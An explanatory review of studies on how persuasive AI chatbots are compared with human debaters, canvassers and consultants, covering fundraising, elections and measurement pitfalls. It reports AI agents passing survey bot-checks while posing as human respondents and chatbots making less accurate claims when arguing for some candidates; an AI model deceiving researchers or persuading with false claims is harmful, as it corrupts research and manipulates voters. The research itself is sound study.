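The paper's June 2026 title, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, could easily be read as applying to any setting. In the November version, the researchers narrowed the claim by adding "in text-based dialogue". The longer title is more accurate, and it still describes an important result, since campaigns and charities do contact people by text.

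### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment tested persuasion through charity fundraising, which suits most canvassers better than changing opinions about the monarchy. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Persuadees had a typed conversation with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI on a neutral subject. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

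The first version of the paper gives these results, in pence per person:

| Comparison | Difference in average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers against the neutral chat | 6.4 | 0.0 to 12.8 |
| AI against the neutral chat | 17.2 | 11.3 to 23.1 |
| AI against canvassers | 10.8 | 6.4 to 15.1 |

AI's estimated effect was about 2.7 times the canvassers' (17.2 divided by 6.4), or more than three times in the November version. Both ratios are very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result. The difference in pence is a better guide, and it clearly favoured AI.

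AI raised the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points compared with the canvassers. Among those who donated, the average donation was also 12.9 pence larger with AI. The second comparison includes only donors, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are similar.

Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice, a strategy that had worked in earlier research on political action. But persuadees rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including six it had not been told to use. Claude may have used those six well anyway, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have rated it highly on everything, in which case the ratings would be weak evidence of why they donated.

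The donation test is fairer to the canvassers than the policy debates in one way, because they knew the charity. But they still had to persuade by typing, and the stakes were small. The firm's past donors gave an average of about £36 each of their own money, whereas the people being persuaded here were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus they had just received. The experiment measures behaviour rather than stated attitudes, but it does not show that Claude would outdo the same canvassers on a high street.

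### Professional messages and campaign videos

Political campaigns also pay people to produce written messages and videos, which can't reply to their audience. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared messages that professional political consultants wrote for the study with messages by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The 4,955 American participants read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged.

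On average, GPT-4's ordinary messages shifted people's views by about 2 to 3 scale points more than the consultants' messages did. But GPT-4 was significantly ahead only when it argued for one political side's positions, namely that elections are rigged (by 4.1 points), that deportations are a good solution (3.4) and that vaccine mandates are a bad one (6.3). When the messages argued the opposite positions, the consultants did about as well. The deportation difference is also no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

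The model might be unusually good at right-leaning arguments, or these consultants might have been less good at them. Different consultants could have produced a different result, and so could different debaters. Any average across many AI-human comparisons also depends on which people the AI was compared with, since it mixes weak and strong opponents.

AI's lead may have been smaller here because consultants writing messages had time to revise, unlike people in a live chat. But the model was also much older, and the issues and country were different, so the two studies can't show whether time pressure explains the difference.

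Earlier research had found that chatbots were no more persuasive than standard campaign practices, but a March 2026 benchmarking study found that conversations with newer models changed attitudes more than human-made advocacy videos did. The study tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants.

The comparison is useful to a campaign, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Unlike a video, a chat replies to the individual and requires active participation, so a human typing replies might also have done better than the video. A video can also reach people who would never agree to a conversation, so an advantage per participant may not mean more votes per pound spent.

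The second experiment in the benchmarking study compared four models on immigration and the minimum wage. Each model tried to persuade people who initially disagreed with the position it argued for. Some models were simply told to persuade, and others were told to use information. The table shows the effects in percentage points, relative to a placebo chat, on a yes-or-no version of the attitude question.

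| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

With both instructions combined, Claude ranked first and Grok last, and the researchers describe this ranking as stable. It was fairly stable across the two issues but not across instructions, since GPT-5 had the largest effect with the plain instruction and the smallest with the instruction to use information. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so some of the smaller gaps could be noise, but a single instruction would clearly be a poor basis for ranking these models.

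The models also had larger effects when they argued for the more liberal position than when they argued against it. The two groups of participants started with different views, so the difference could reflect which group was easier to persuade rather than which side the models argued better.

On average, the instruction to use information did not increase persuasion, contrary to the Levers result. The researchers looked for an explanation in the transcripts and found that GPT-5 with the plain instruction often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative. Attitudes changed more in conversations with more of this urging, but not in those with more sources and numbers. This is again only a correlation across transcripts, so it doesn't show that urging people to act persuades them.

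These results complicate the explanation that AI is more persuasive than people because it gives more facts. In the policy conversations used to compare AI with debaters and canvassers, every model was instructed to provide information. If some of those models respond to that instruction as GPT-5 did, a different one might have made AI's lead larger.

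## Measuring attitudes before and after a conversation

Apart from the quiz answers and the donations to Save the Children, most of the AI effects described so far were measured by asking people to rate their own views before and after a conversation. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that a rating reflects what someone thinks.

### Questions and scales

Changing a question's wording can shift answers more than a chatbot does. Americans support spending on "assistance to the poor" much more than spending on "welfare". Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated this comparison in three samples in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* and found a gap of 17 to 20 scale points. In the Levers experiments, the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points.

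In a persuasion study, both groups answer the same question, so its wording alone does not create a difference between them. But the wording does determine which attitude the study measures. A chatbot that raises support for "assistance to the poor" may not have changed anyone's mind about "welfare".

Asking several questions makes a result less dependent on the wording of any one of them. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) asked three questions about each issue in two experiments with American adults. The immigration questions covered border spending, the number of immigrants, and business-sponsored visas. Participants answered each on a 7-point scale, and the researchers averaged the three answers into an index.

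An average is useful only if the questions measure the same attitude. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Researchers can estimate it from factor loadings, which show how strongly each question correlates with the attitude behind all of them:

reliability = (sum of loadings)² ÷ [(sum of loadings)² + sum of (1 − loading²)]

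The immigration loadings were 0.50, 0.91 and 0.75, which gives the index a reliability of 4.67 ÷ (4.67 + 1.36), or about 0.77. The question about the number of immigrants is slightly more reliable alone (0.91² = 0.83), because the border question adds a lot of noise to the index. In the second experiment, on politics in school classrooms, the index has a reliability of about 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the best single question. These calculations treat everything the questions don't share as noise, although some of it may be a real opinion about, say, border spending.

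Random noise makes a real effect harder to detect and smaller when expressed in standard deviations, but it doesn't produce a false effect on average, because it affects both groups. If a quarter of the variance in the congestion-charge example was noise, a perfectly reliable scale would have a standard deviation of about 24 points instead of 28, and the effect would be 0.29 standard deviations instead of 0.25.

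A 7-point scale is also coarse. Each step equals 16.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale, so someone whose view shifts by 5 points may well choose the same answer again. A 0 to 100 scale can record that shift, but it can also record an accidental movement of the mouse. Averaging three 7-point questions is a compromise, since one step on one question moves the average by 5.6 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

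Argyle and colleagues found effects of about 2.5 to 4 scale points. Effects of that size would result if roughly half to three-quarters of the participants moved one step on one of the three questions and the rest did not move.

Ceiling effects arise when people already agree and their ratings have little room to rise. A chatbot that closes a tenth of the gap between each person's rating and 100 would move someone at 20 by 8 points and someone at 90 by 1, so its measured effect would depend heavily on who takes part. Researchers can check for this by reporting the effect separately for people with different starting views.

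Argyle and colleagues largely avoided ceiling effects by having the model argue against each participant's initial position. Participants with neutral views heard one side or the other, although a programming error gave all of them the pro-immigration side in the first experiment. Because the study mostly measured effects on people who disagreed with the message, its results cannot be compared directly with those from studies that include supporters.

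### Answers that please the researcher

Participants may guess what a study is testing and give the answers they think the researchers want, which would create a demand effect. The purpose is easy to guess when a chatbot spends several minutes arguing for a higher minimum wage between two identical questions about the minimum wage.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by telling some people the hypothesis. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants. One experiment, for example, tested whether people are less willing to attack a country if it is a democracy. The researchers then compared the treatment effect among people who knew the hypothesis with the effect among those who had not been told:

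(treatment − control, told) − (treatment − control, not told)

If people try to help, the difference should be positive. On average, it was indistinguishable from zero.

Mummolo and Peterson also offered some people 25 cents to answer in a way that supported the hypothesis. The offer increased the effect in the democracy experiment by 14 percentage points on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics. So some participants can produce the expected result, but they don't seem to do it without being paid.

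The evidence doesn't rule out small demand effects. In one comparison, people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment showed a 6-point larger effect in the next one, though the difference was not statistically significant. They made up about 38% of the sample, so in the worst case they would have inflated the overall effect by 2 to 3 points. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) used a similar method on 11 standard economics tasks and estimated bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations, which would be 3.6 scale points with the 28-point standard deviation above.

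A bias of that size could explain much of a 3-point effect but not the 12.8-point effect of AI in the canvasser experiment. It is also unclear how well these results apply to chatbots. Mummolo and Peterson argue that online surveys are relatively safe from this bias partly because nobody is there to give participants subtle cues, but a chatbot could give such cues, and participants may want to please it. Researchers could repeat Mummolo and Peterson's test with chatbots by telling a random half of each group what the study expects the chatbot to do.

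### Answers that express loyalty

People also use survey answers to show support for their party. A voter may know that unemployment fell under the other party's president and still say that it rose. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better. When the question mentioned the opposing party, ratings of the same figures were 5.2 to 9.5 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale. People may have given lower ratings out of loyalty, or they may really interpret a small change differently depending on who is in charge.

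One way to test whether people believe their survey answers is to pay them for correct ones. Mummolo and Peterson cite an earlier study in which small bonuses halved the gap between the parties' supporters on factual questions. People who change their answer for a few cents probably didn't firmly believe the first one.

In a persuasion experiment, party loyalty could hide a real effect if a participant accepts the chatbot's argument but keeps giving their party's answer. Paying participants for accurate answers can reveal an effect on a factual belief, such as whether the minimum wage reduces employment, but not on support for a higher minimum wage, because there is no correct answer to reward.

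### Answering the same question twice

Asking people for their views before a conversation makes the estimate of its effect more precise, but they may then stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. Researchers can test for this by randomizing who is asked beforehand. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without the earlier question in six experiments and found no significant difference in treatment effects.

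Jordan and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale, with six experiments in each of three samples and 13,163 people in total. The effect was smaller with the earlier question in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and it shrank by 20% on average (interval 11.5% to 28.5%). They still recommend the earlier question for most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias.

If the same shrinkage applied to chatbots, a measured effect of 8 points would have been 10 without the earlier question. Before-and-after studies may therefore slightly understate persuasion. But none of the six experiments involved a conversation, and three only changed the wording of a question.

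Putting more survey questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage, which was, if anything, slightly larger when they were further apart. Many people also don't notice that they have changed their answer, which limits how much pressure they can feel to be consistent. Half of those who changed it said that their view had stayed about the same.

Argyle and colleagues had a useful check on this problem. They asked participants, only after the conversation or message, how likely they were to vote for a candidate who shared the position the model had argued for. Participants therefore had no earlier answer to repeat, and the effects on this answer were about as large as those on policy views.

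### People who aren't reading, and answers written by AI

Some participants click through a survey without reading it. Jordan and colleagues used six quality checks and removed anyone who failed at least two. This excluded about one in eight people recruited through the survey marketplace Lucid, but fewer than one in a hundred from Prolific.

Inattention usually makes effects look smaller. If a chatbot shifts attentive people's attitudes by 8 points and 12% of participants pay no attention, the average effect is about 7 points. Researchers can exclude inattentive participants, but they should identify them before the conversation, because the chatbot may affect who fails a later check, just as it may affect who quits.

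Inattention also makes the evidence on demand effects less reassuring. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants couldn't identify the hypothesis a few minutes after being told it. Sood suggests that this may be why the study found little sign of demand effects, in *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Someone who has just typed seven replies to a chatbot has probably paid more attention than those participants did, and may be better at giving researchers what they want.

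AI-written answers are harder to catch. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys on its own and passed 99.8% of the data-quality checks, including logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions designed to expose a machine. Passing an attention check is no longer good evidence that a person is answering.

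Westwood showed that chatbots can infiltrate online survey data but did not measure how often they do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the problem and mixes up different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* describes a study, also with authors who have ties to Prolific, that found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far. An outside researcher called that study rigorous but warned about organized human fraud.

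Even a small share of AI participants could distort a persuasion study. Suppose a chatbot shifts real people's attitudes by 7 points, but 5% of the participants are AI agents whose answers shift by 40. The measured effect would be 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 40 = 8.65 points. Agents whose answers barely change would reduce the measured effect instead. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it spreads the agents across both groups without removing them.

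Human participants may also have a language model write their replies. Disabling copy and paste makes this less convenient, but it won't stop software that can type.

### Policy views and tolerance of opponents

Measuring one attitude well may tell researchers little about another. Argyle and colleagues measured policy views and what they call democratic reciprocity, meaning whether people see their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 used one of four persuasive strategies, while the control groups read or chatted about board games.

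The table shows where each strategy had a statistically significant effect.

| Strategy | Tailored to the person | Policy views | Tolerance of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single generic message | No | Both issues | Neither |
| Single tailored message | Yes | Both issues | Neither |
| Six-turn conversation with arguments | Yes | Both issues | Schools only |
| Six-turn motivational interview | Yes | Schools only | Schools only |

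In a motivational interview, the model offers no arguments of its own and asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

People generally moved towards the other side's policy without thinking better of the people who support it. They did think better of them after the conversations about schools, but the model often argued there that children should learn to tolerate different views, so this may have been a direct effect of its arguments for tolerance. Researchers who measured only policy views could easily have concluded that AI reduces political division, while measuring only tolerance might have led them to conclude that AI barely persuades people.

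The strategies did not become more effective in the order shown in the table, although the researchers had expected them to. The message tailored to people's demographics and political views was not clearly better than the generic one. The conversation with arguments did no better than the single messages, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest. The experiments could detect differences of about 2 scale points, so they may have missed smaller benefits.

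The finding on tailoring fits the Levers experiments, where personal information added only 0.4 points. But a chat with GPT-4o in those experiments was 2.9 points more persuasive than a static message, which conflicts with the finding on conversation. Argyle and colleagues used an older model, and their conversations were shorter than those in the Levers experiments, lasting a few minutes at most.

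### What a rating misses

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that before-and-after surveys miss much of what happens in conversations with chatbots. How people respond to an argument depends on what they think the chatbot is, how they believe it works, and whether they know how to judge its claims. In most experiments, researchers don't ask about these things, though one participant may see the chatbot as an expert with access to all human knowledge while another sees it as a mouthpiece for its makers.

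Wardle and colleagues take their evidence from the published transcripts of an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues call this response negative anthropomorphism, meaning that people attribute human failings to the machine and use them as a reason to ignore it. Another participant wrote, "I can't argue with a computer," and others claimed that liberals program all chatbots.

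These quotations show that some people describe the chatbot as naive, which a rating of the conspiracy theory would not have revealed. They don't show that this view causes resistance. Someone determined to keep a belief may look for a fault in whoever challenges it, and might have called a human debunker naive too. The article also doesn't report how common these responses were.

Wardle and colleagues also argue that a randomized trial cannot control a treatment that differs in every conversation. In the conspiracy experiment, the chatbot produced about 1.4 million words from one short set of instructions. But researchers don't need identical conversations to estimate an average effect. Field experiments can measure the effect of sending canvassers, for example, even though every doorstep conversation is different. The estimate applies to the particular combination of model, instructions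 and participants, so it is important to report the exact model and instructions, as Wardle and colleagues recommend.

An average change in belief can hide people who moved the other way. A frustrating debunking chat may strengthen some participants' belief in a conspiracy theory, but an angry transcript can't establish that. Researchers can instead compare participants' ratings before and after a debunking chat with those of a group who had a neutral chat. If noticeably more people moved towards the conspiracy theory after the debunking chat, it probably pushed some of them there.

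Wardle and colleagues accept that randomized trials are valuable for detecting effects, but want other methods to help explain them. Transcripts are a good source of explanations to test. For example, researchers could test whether people resist persuasion because they are talking to a machine by telling a randomly chosen group that their partner is human. Wardle and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Boissin, Costello and colleagues whose title reports that conversational AI reduces conspiracy beliefs "even when perceived as human". This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people knowing they are talking to an AI, though some individuals may still resist because they know.

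## Which issues are tested, and how firmly people already hold their views

Suppose two people rate their support for a congestion charge at 80 out of 100. One runs a cycling campaign and has read the council's traffic studies, while the other vaguely feels that fewer cars would be nice. A chatbot arguing against the charge will probably shift the second person's view more, but the scale doesn't distinguish between them.

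Psychologists use the term "attitude strength" for how firmly a person holds a view. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty, who edited a standard book on the subject in 1995, define a strong attitude as one that lasts, resists attack, affects how a person takes in new information, and guides behaviour. Attitudes also vary in importance (how much the person cares about the issue), certainty (how sure they are of their view), and knowledge (how much they know about the issue). A view can also be tied to an identity, such as being a Republican or a farmer. These features overlap only partly. For example, someone can care deeply about immigration and know little about it.

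A person can give an extreme rating without holding the view firmly. They may answer 100 to a question they had never considered, then drop to 60 after hearing one good objection.

### People who have heard it before

Participants may also show no change because the argument had already persuaded them before the experiment began. Druckman and Leeper (2012), in *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, use the term "pretreatment" for this earlier exposure, which can come from the news or from conversation. The experiment then measures only the effect of hearing the argument again.

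Suppose an argument moves anyone who hasn't heard it by 8 scale points. If three in four participants have already heard it and changed their minds, the chat moves only the remaining quarter, and the average effect is 2 points. The argument looks weak even though it moved every participant by 8 points when they first heard it.

Earlier exposure and resistance both produce small effects, but people who have already absorbed the usual arguments might still respond to a new one, whereas resistant people would reject that too. By contrast, nobody in Google DeepMind's health task could have had an earlier view of the two invented supplements.

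### Three elections and a ballot measure

The best evidence on how much the topic affects persuasion comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). In August and September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that was randomly assigned both a candidate to support and a focus, either policy or the candidates' personal qualities. Participants chose the policy or quality that mattered most to them.

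In 2025 the researchers ran similar experiments before national elections in Canada (1,530 people, Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (2,118 people, Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki). All the chats were about policy. Some participants talked to an AI with the standard instructions, and others talked to an AI that was told not to use a particular strategy.

The candidate experiments had no neutral chat, so their main result is the gap between people who talked to one AI and people who talked to the opposing one. The table shows these gaps for the standard instructions.

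| Outcome | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference, scale points | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| 95% interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Would vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski, percentage points | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Would vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki, percentage points | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

Each gap combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposite sides. In Canada and Poland, a single AI moved people by about 5 points from before to after the chat. That change is the figure to compare with the average effect of 9.4 points in the Levers experiments, which was measured against people who heard no argument.

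The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on the candidate scale. This isn't directly comparable with the roughly 10 points reported for opposition voters in Canada and Poland, which are percentage points of vote choice, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper. The gaps in the table are easier to compare, and on candidate preference they were about three and a half times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States.

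The fourth experiment took place in Massachusetts in the week before the November 2024 election, in which the state voted on whether to legalize psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents talked to either an AI that argued for the measure or a control AI. Strong supporters talked to either an AI that argued against it or the control. Everyone in between talked to an AI that argued for one side or the other. The table gives the effects in scale points.

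| Question | Strong opponents, AI in favour minus control | People in between, AI in favour minus AI against | Strong supporters, AI against minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ballot measure | 14.8 | 22.7 | −5.6 |
| Legalizing psychedelics | 17.2 | 16.1 | −5.1 |
| Legalizing drugs in general | 7.6 | 8.9 | −4.1 |
| Legalizing cannabis | −1.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

None of the effects on cannabis was statistically significant. Massachusetts voters may already have had settled views on it, having legalized it in 2016, or they may not have applied arguments about psychedelics to another drug. Opponents of the ballot measure seem to have changed their views more than supporters, but there were only 99 strong opponents. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons at a referee's request, and they removed their interpretation of it.

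### Why Americans moved less on their candidates

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so additional facts had less effect. The Massachusetts result supports this. The gap among people without extreme views was 22.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the presidential candidates, so Americans aren't generally hard to persuade. However, the participants all came from one state, and the ballot measure was probably less familiar and less tied to party identity than a presidential vote.

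The explanation also fits experiments in which researchers told the AI not to use facts, evidence or reasoning. The gap fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Telling the AI not to tailor its arguments to the person made no clear difference in Poland. If people are persuaded mostly by information, those who already have it should change their views less.

One referee called the no-facts instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it banned critical thinking as well as facts. The researchers replied with sample outputs in which the AI compared Carney to a ship's captain and a skilled gardener. These appeals are coherent, but comparing the AI with and without the instruction still can't separate the effect of facts from that of reasoning.

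The claims also did not have to be true to persuade people. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the AIs made less accurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates in all three countries. As in the Levers experiments, inaccuracy gave no clear persuasive advantage.

The American experiment differed from the others in several ways besides the candidates' fame. Half of its chats were about personal qualities, and these persuaded people less than the chats about policy. The regression results imply a gap of about 3.8 points for the policy chats and 1.9 for the chats about personal qualities. Comparing only policy chats therefore reduces the ratio between the countries from about 3.5 to 2.6.

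The American AI's second task was to make people who opposed its candidate less likely to vote. Vargiu and Nai, two of the paper's referees, pointed out that this could produce a mixed message. The researchers agreed that the task might have backfired and dropped it from the later experiments. The task had no detectable effect on opponents' stated likelihood of voting, but it may have made the AI less persuasive about the candidates.

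The models may have mattered too. The American chats took place at least half a year before the others, and in the Levers experiments, two versions of GPT-4o a similar time apart differed clearly in persuasiveness. The researchers found no significant differences between the models used within Canada and Poland, but that comparison doesn't include the American set-up.

Differences between the participants are a less convincing explanation. People who trusted AI more tended to shift their views more, but average trust in each country (54 out of 100 in the United States, 42 in Canada and 58 in Poland) doesn't match the pattern of effects. Average political interest was similar in all three countries. The Americans didn't seem less engaged either, since their first message averaged about 32 words, compared with 24 in Canada and 15 in Poland.

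The Polish experiment partly tests whether persuasion works differently in two-party and multi-party elections, because participants also said how they would vote in a run-off between the two main candidates. The gap was 11.4 percentage points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki, larger than in the first-round question, which had more candidates. Having only two candidates therefore doesn't make people hard to persuade. But a run-off differs from a system in which most voters have identified with one of two parties for years.

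There is also weak evidence against the explanation based on familiarity. Trzaskowski had narrowly lost the 2020 presidential election, while Nawrocki had never held elected office. If new information matters most, the AI promoting Nawrocki should perhaps have done better, but each AI moved people by 5.2 points. The evidence is weak because both AIs could discuss both candidates, and the scale measures only preference for one over the other.

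Vargiu and Nai raised that limitation of the scale in their review. A rating of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates, dislikes both or doesn't care. The researchers defended the scale as the cleanest measure of the effect and noted that vote choice, which allowed other answers, changed by a similar amount. But only separate ratings of each candidate could show whether views of Harris were easier to change than views of Trump, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

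Americans' views of the candidates seem to have been unusually firm. Their ratings before the chat, together with the experimental conditions, accounted for 94% of the variation in ratings afterwards, compared with about 80% in Canada and Poland. The presidential chats had no detectable effect on feelings towards Democrats or Republicans, so people could shift a little on a candidate without changing how they felt about the party. In exploratory analyses across the experiments, people who were more involved in politics still moved, but less than others. Involvement probably goes along with earlier exposure, certainty and party loyalty, so these analyses don't identify which of them matters.

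Earlier exposure is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison between countries can't show how large a part. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of participants the main arguments a week before the chat. If the chat then moved that half less, but both halves shifted by the same total amount from start to finish, earlier exposure would be the reason.

### Talking about the issue that matters most

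Lin and colleagues tested persuasion on topics that people chose themselves. A referee objected that people with clear priorities may have firmer opinions on those issues, and that the issues may be closely tied to a party. Opinions on a less important issue could be easier to shift and still influence a vote.

The researchers had expected the largest effects on the issue people considered most important, presumably because people would care about the arguments. In their reply, they accepted that the opposite was possible, since people may already know most of what there is to know about that issue, or may become more defensive when they think about it.

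Effects appeared to vary by topic, but people chose their own topics, so the variation may come from differences between the people who chose each one. The researchers recommend randomly assigning people to topics in future studies.

### Resistance and lack of room

A small effect may also mean that a rating had little room to change. The median American participant was already 100% likely to vote. Among Harris supporters who started below 100, those who talked to the pro-Harris AI ended up 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. Among those who started at 100, the gap was 0.5 points. For Trump supporters, the corresponding gaps were 4.0 and 0.8.

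Many participants started at 0 or 100 on the candidate scale, so Vargiu and Nai suggested excluding those who were already at the end the AI was pushing towards. The researchers replied that they had addressed this by analysing supporters and opponents separately. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris AI had most of the scale left to move along but moved by only 3.9 points, which suggests resistance or earlier exposure rather than a lack of room on the scale.

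The end of a scale can also hide movement away from it. Two people might both answer 100, although one would answer 140 if the scale went that far. If an argument lowers each person's support by 20 points, that person will still answer 100, while the other will answer 80. Asking how certain people are, or how they would vote, can help distinguish them. When a referee objected that a shift from 100 to 98 is nearly meaningless, the researchers pointed to the changes in vote choice of 2 to 3 percentage points.

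Chance can also move people at the end of a scale in only one direction. In Poland, supporters of Nawrocki moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after talking to a pro-Nawrocki AI that avoided facts. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the AI, but there was no neutral chat for comparison, so some of the change could be regression to the mean. They use that explanation for falls in voting likelihood among people who had started at 100.

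The mix of supporters and opponents among participants can considerably change a study's headline figure. Vargiu and Nai note that the most persuasive set-up in the Levers experiments had an estimated effect of 16 points on average, but 26 among people who initially disagreed.

### Issues are a sample too

A study with 50,000 participants and one issue can measure persuasion on that issue very precisely, but it provides much less evidence about political persuasion in general, because views on another issue might be much easier or harder to change. In *Generalizing Survey Experiments Using Topic Sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey propose that researchers define a population of topics and sample many of them at random, as they would sample people. When they did this for party cues, which tell people where a party stands on a policy, the effects varied considerably from one policy to another.

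The uncertainty then has two sources. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effects across issues, *K* the number of issues, *s* the standard deviation of people's answers, and *N* the number of participants, split equally between treatment and control. If participants are spread evenly over the issues, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√(τ² ÷ *K* + 4*s*² ÷ *N*)

More participants reduce only the second term. Suppose that true effects vary across issues with a standard deviation of 4 scale points, and that people's answers have a standard deviation of 28 points, as in the congestion-charge example. The standard errors, in scale points, are then:

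| Number of issues | 1,000 participants | 100,000 participants | Unlimited participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 707 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With four issues, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, however many people take part. But a study with 1,000 participants gains little from testing more than 100 issues.

The same arithmetic applies to elections. The three gaps that Lin and colleagues found average 7.6 points, but treating the elections as a random sample gives a 95% interval from about −3 to 18. The experiments are good evidence that AI shifted preferences in each of these elections, but they provide little evidence about the size of the effect in a typical one. The elections also weren't chosen at random. According to the *Peer Review File*, the researchers chose Canada and Poland because both had major elections soon after the American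 one and team members knew the countries.

Testing only a few issues is less of a problem when a study compares two persuaders on the same issues. The comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers used ten British policy stances, and a stance that is hard for AI to shift is probably hard for a person to shift too. The small number of issues therefore matters only to the extent that AI's lead varies between them, and that lead may vary less than the effects themselves.

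### Broad lists and movable issues

The Levers experiments tested far more issues, using what Hackenburg and colleagues describe as a politically balanced set of 707 issues relevant to the UK. Political balance helps prevent one side's arguments from dominating the result, but it doesn't ensure that the mix of familiar and obscure issues matches what voters encounter. An average that gives a little-known regulation the same weight as immigration describes the typical issue on the list, which may differ from the issues that decide an election.

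Other researchers deliberately choose issues on which people are easy to persuade. Anthropic, for instance, favoured emerging issues on which people were less likely to have settled views. This helps when comparing models, because differences between them are hard to see if nobody changes their mind, but it is a poor way to estimate how far AI could shift public opinion in general.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose the true effects across a broad list of issues are normally distributed with a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 4. If a pilot study identifies the quarter of issues with the largest effects, and the main study uses only those, the average effect in the main study will be about 11 points. That estimate is correct for the selected issues but nearly double the average for the full list.

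## What people do compared with what they say

Campaigns and charities need people to act, but a rating of support measures only what people say, however carefully researchers choose the issues. Most of the experiments described so far used a stated attitude as their endpoint, the outcome on which a study's conclusion rests. Psychologists have long known that stated attitudes do not reliably predict action.

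### An old gap between words and actions

In the early 1930s, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Asians. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused to serve them. LaPiere later wrote to each place to ask whether it would accept Chinese guests, and 118 of the 128 that replied said no.

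LaPiere's study, published in 1934, has obvious flaws. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021), Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues point out that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple. The letter also asked what the owner would do, which is an intention rather than an attitude. In *Attitudes versus actions* (1989), Dockery and Bedeian argue that people commonly misread LaPiere, who was mainly criticizing the use of questionnaires to find out how people tend to act. On that reading, his criticism applies directly to studies that give people a rating scale after a chat.

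In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed the studies that had measured both attitudes and behaviour. The correlations between the two were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero, and he questioned whether stable attitudes existed. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies, Kraus found a higher average correlation of 0.38.

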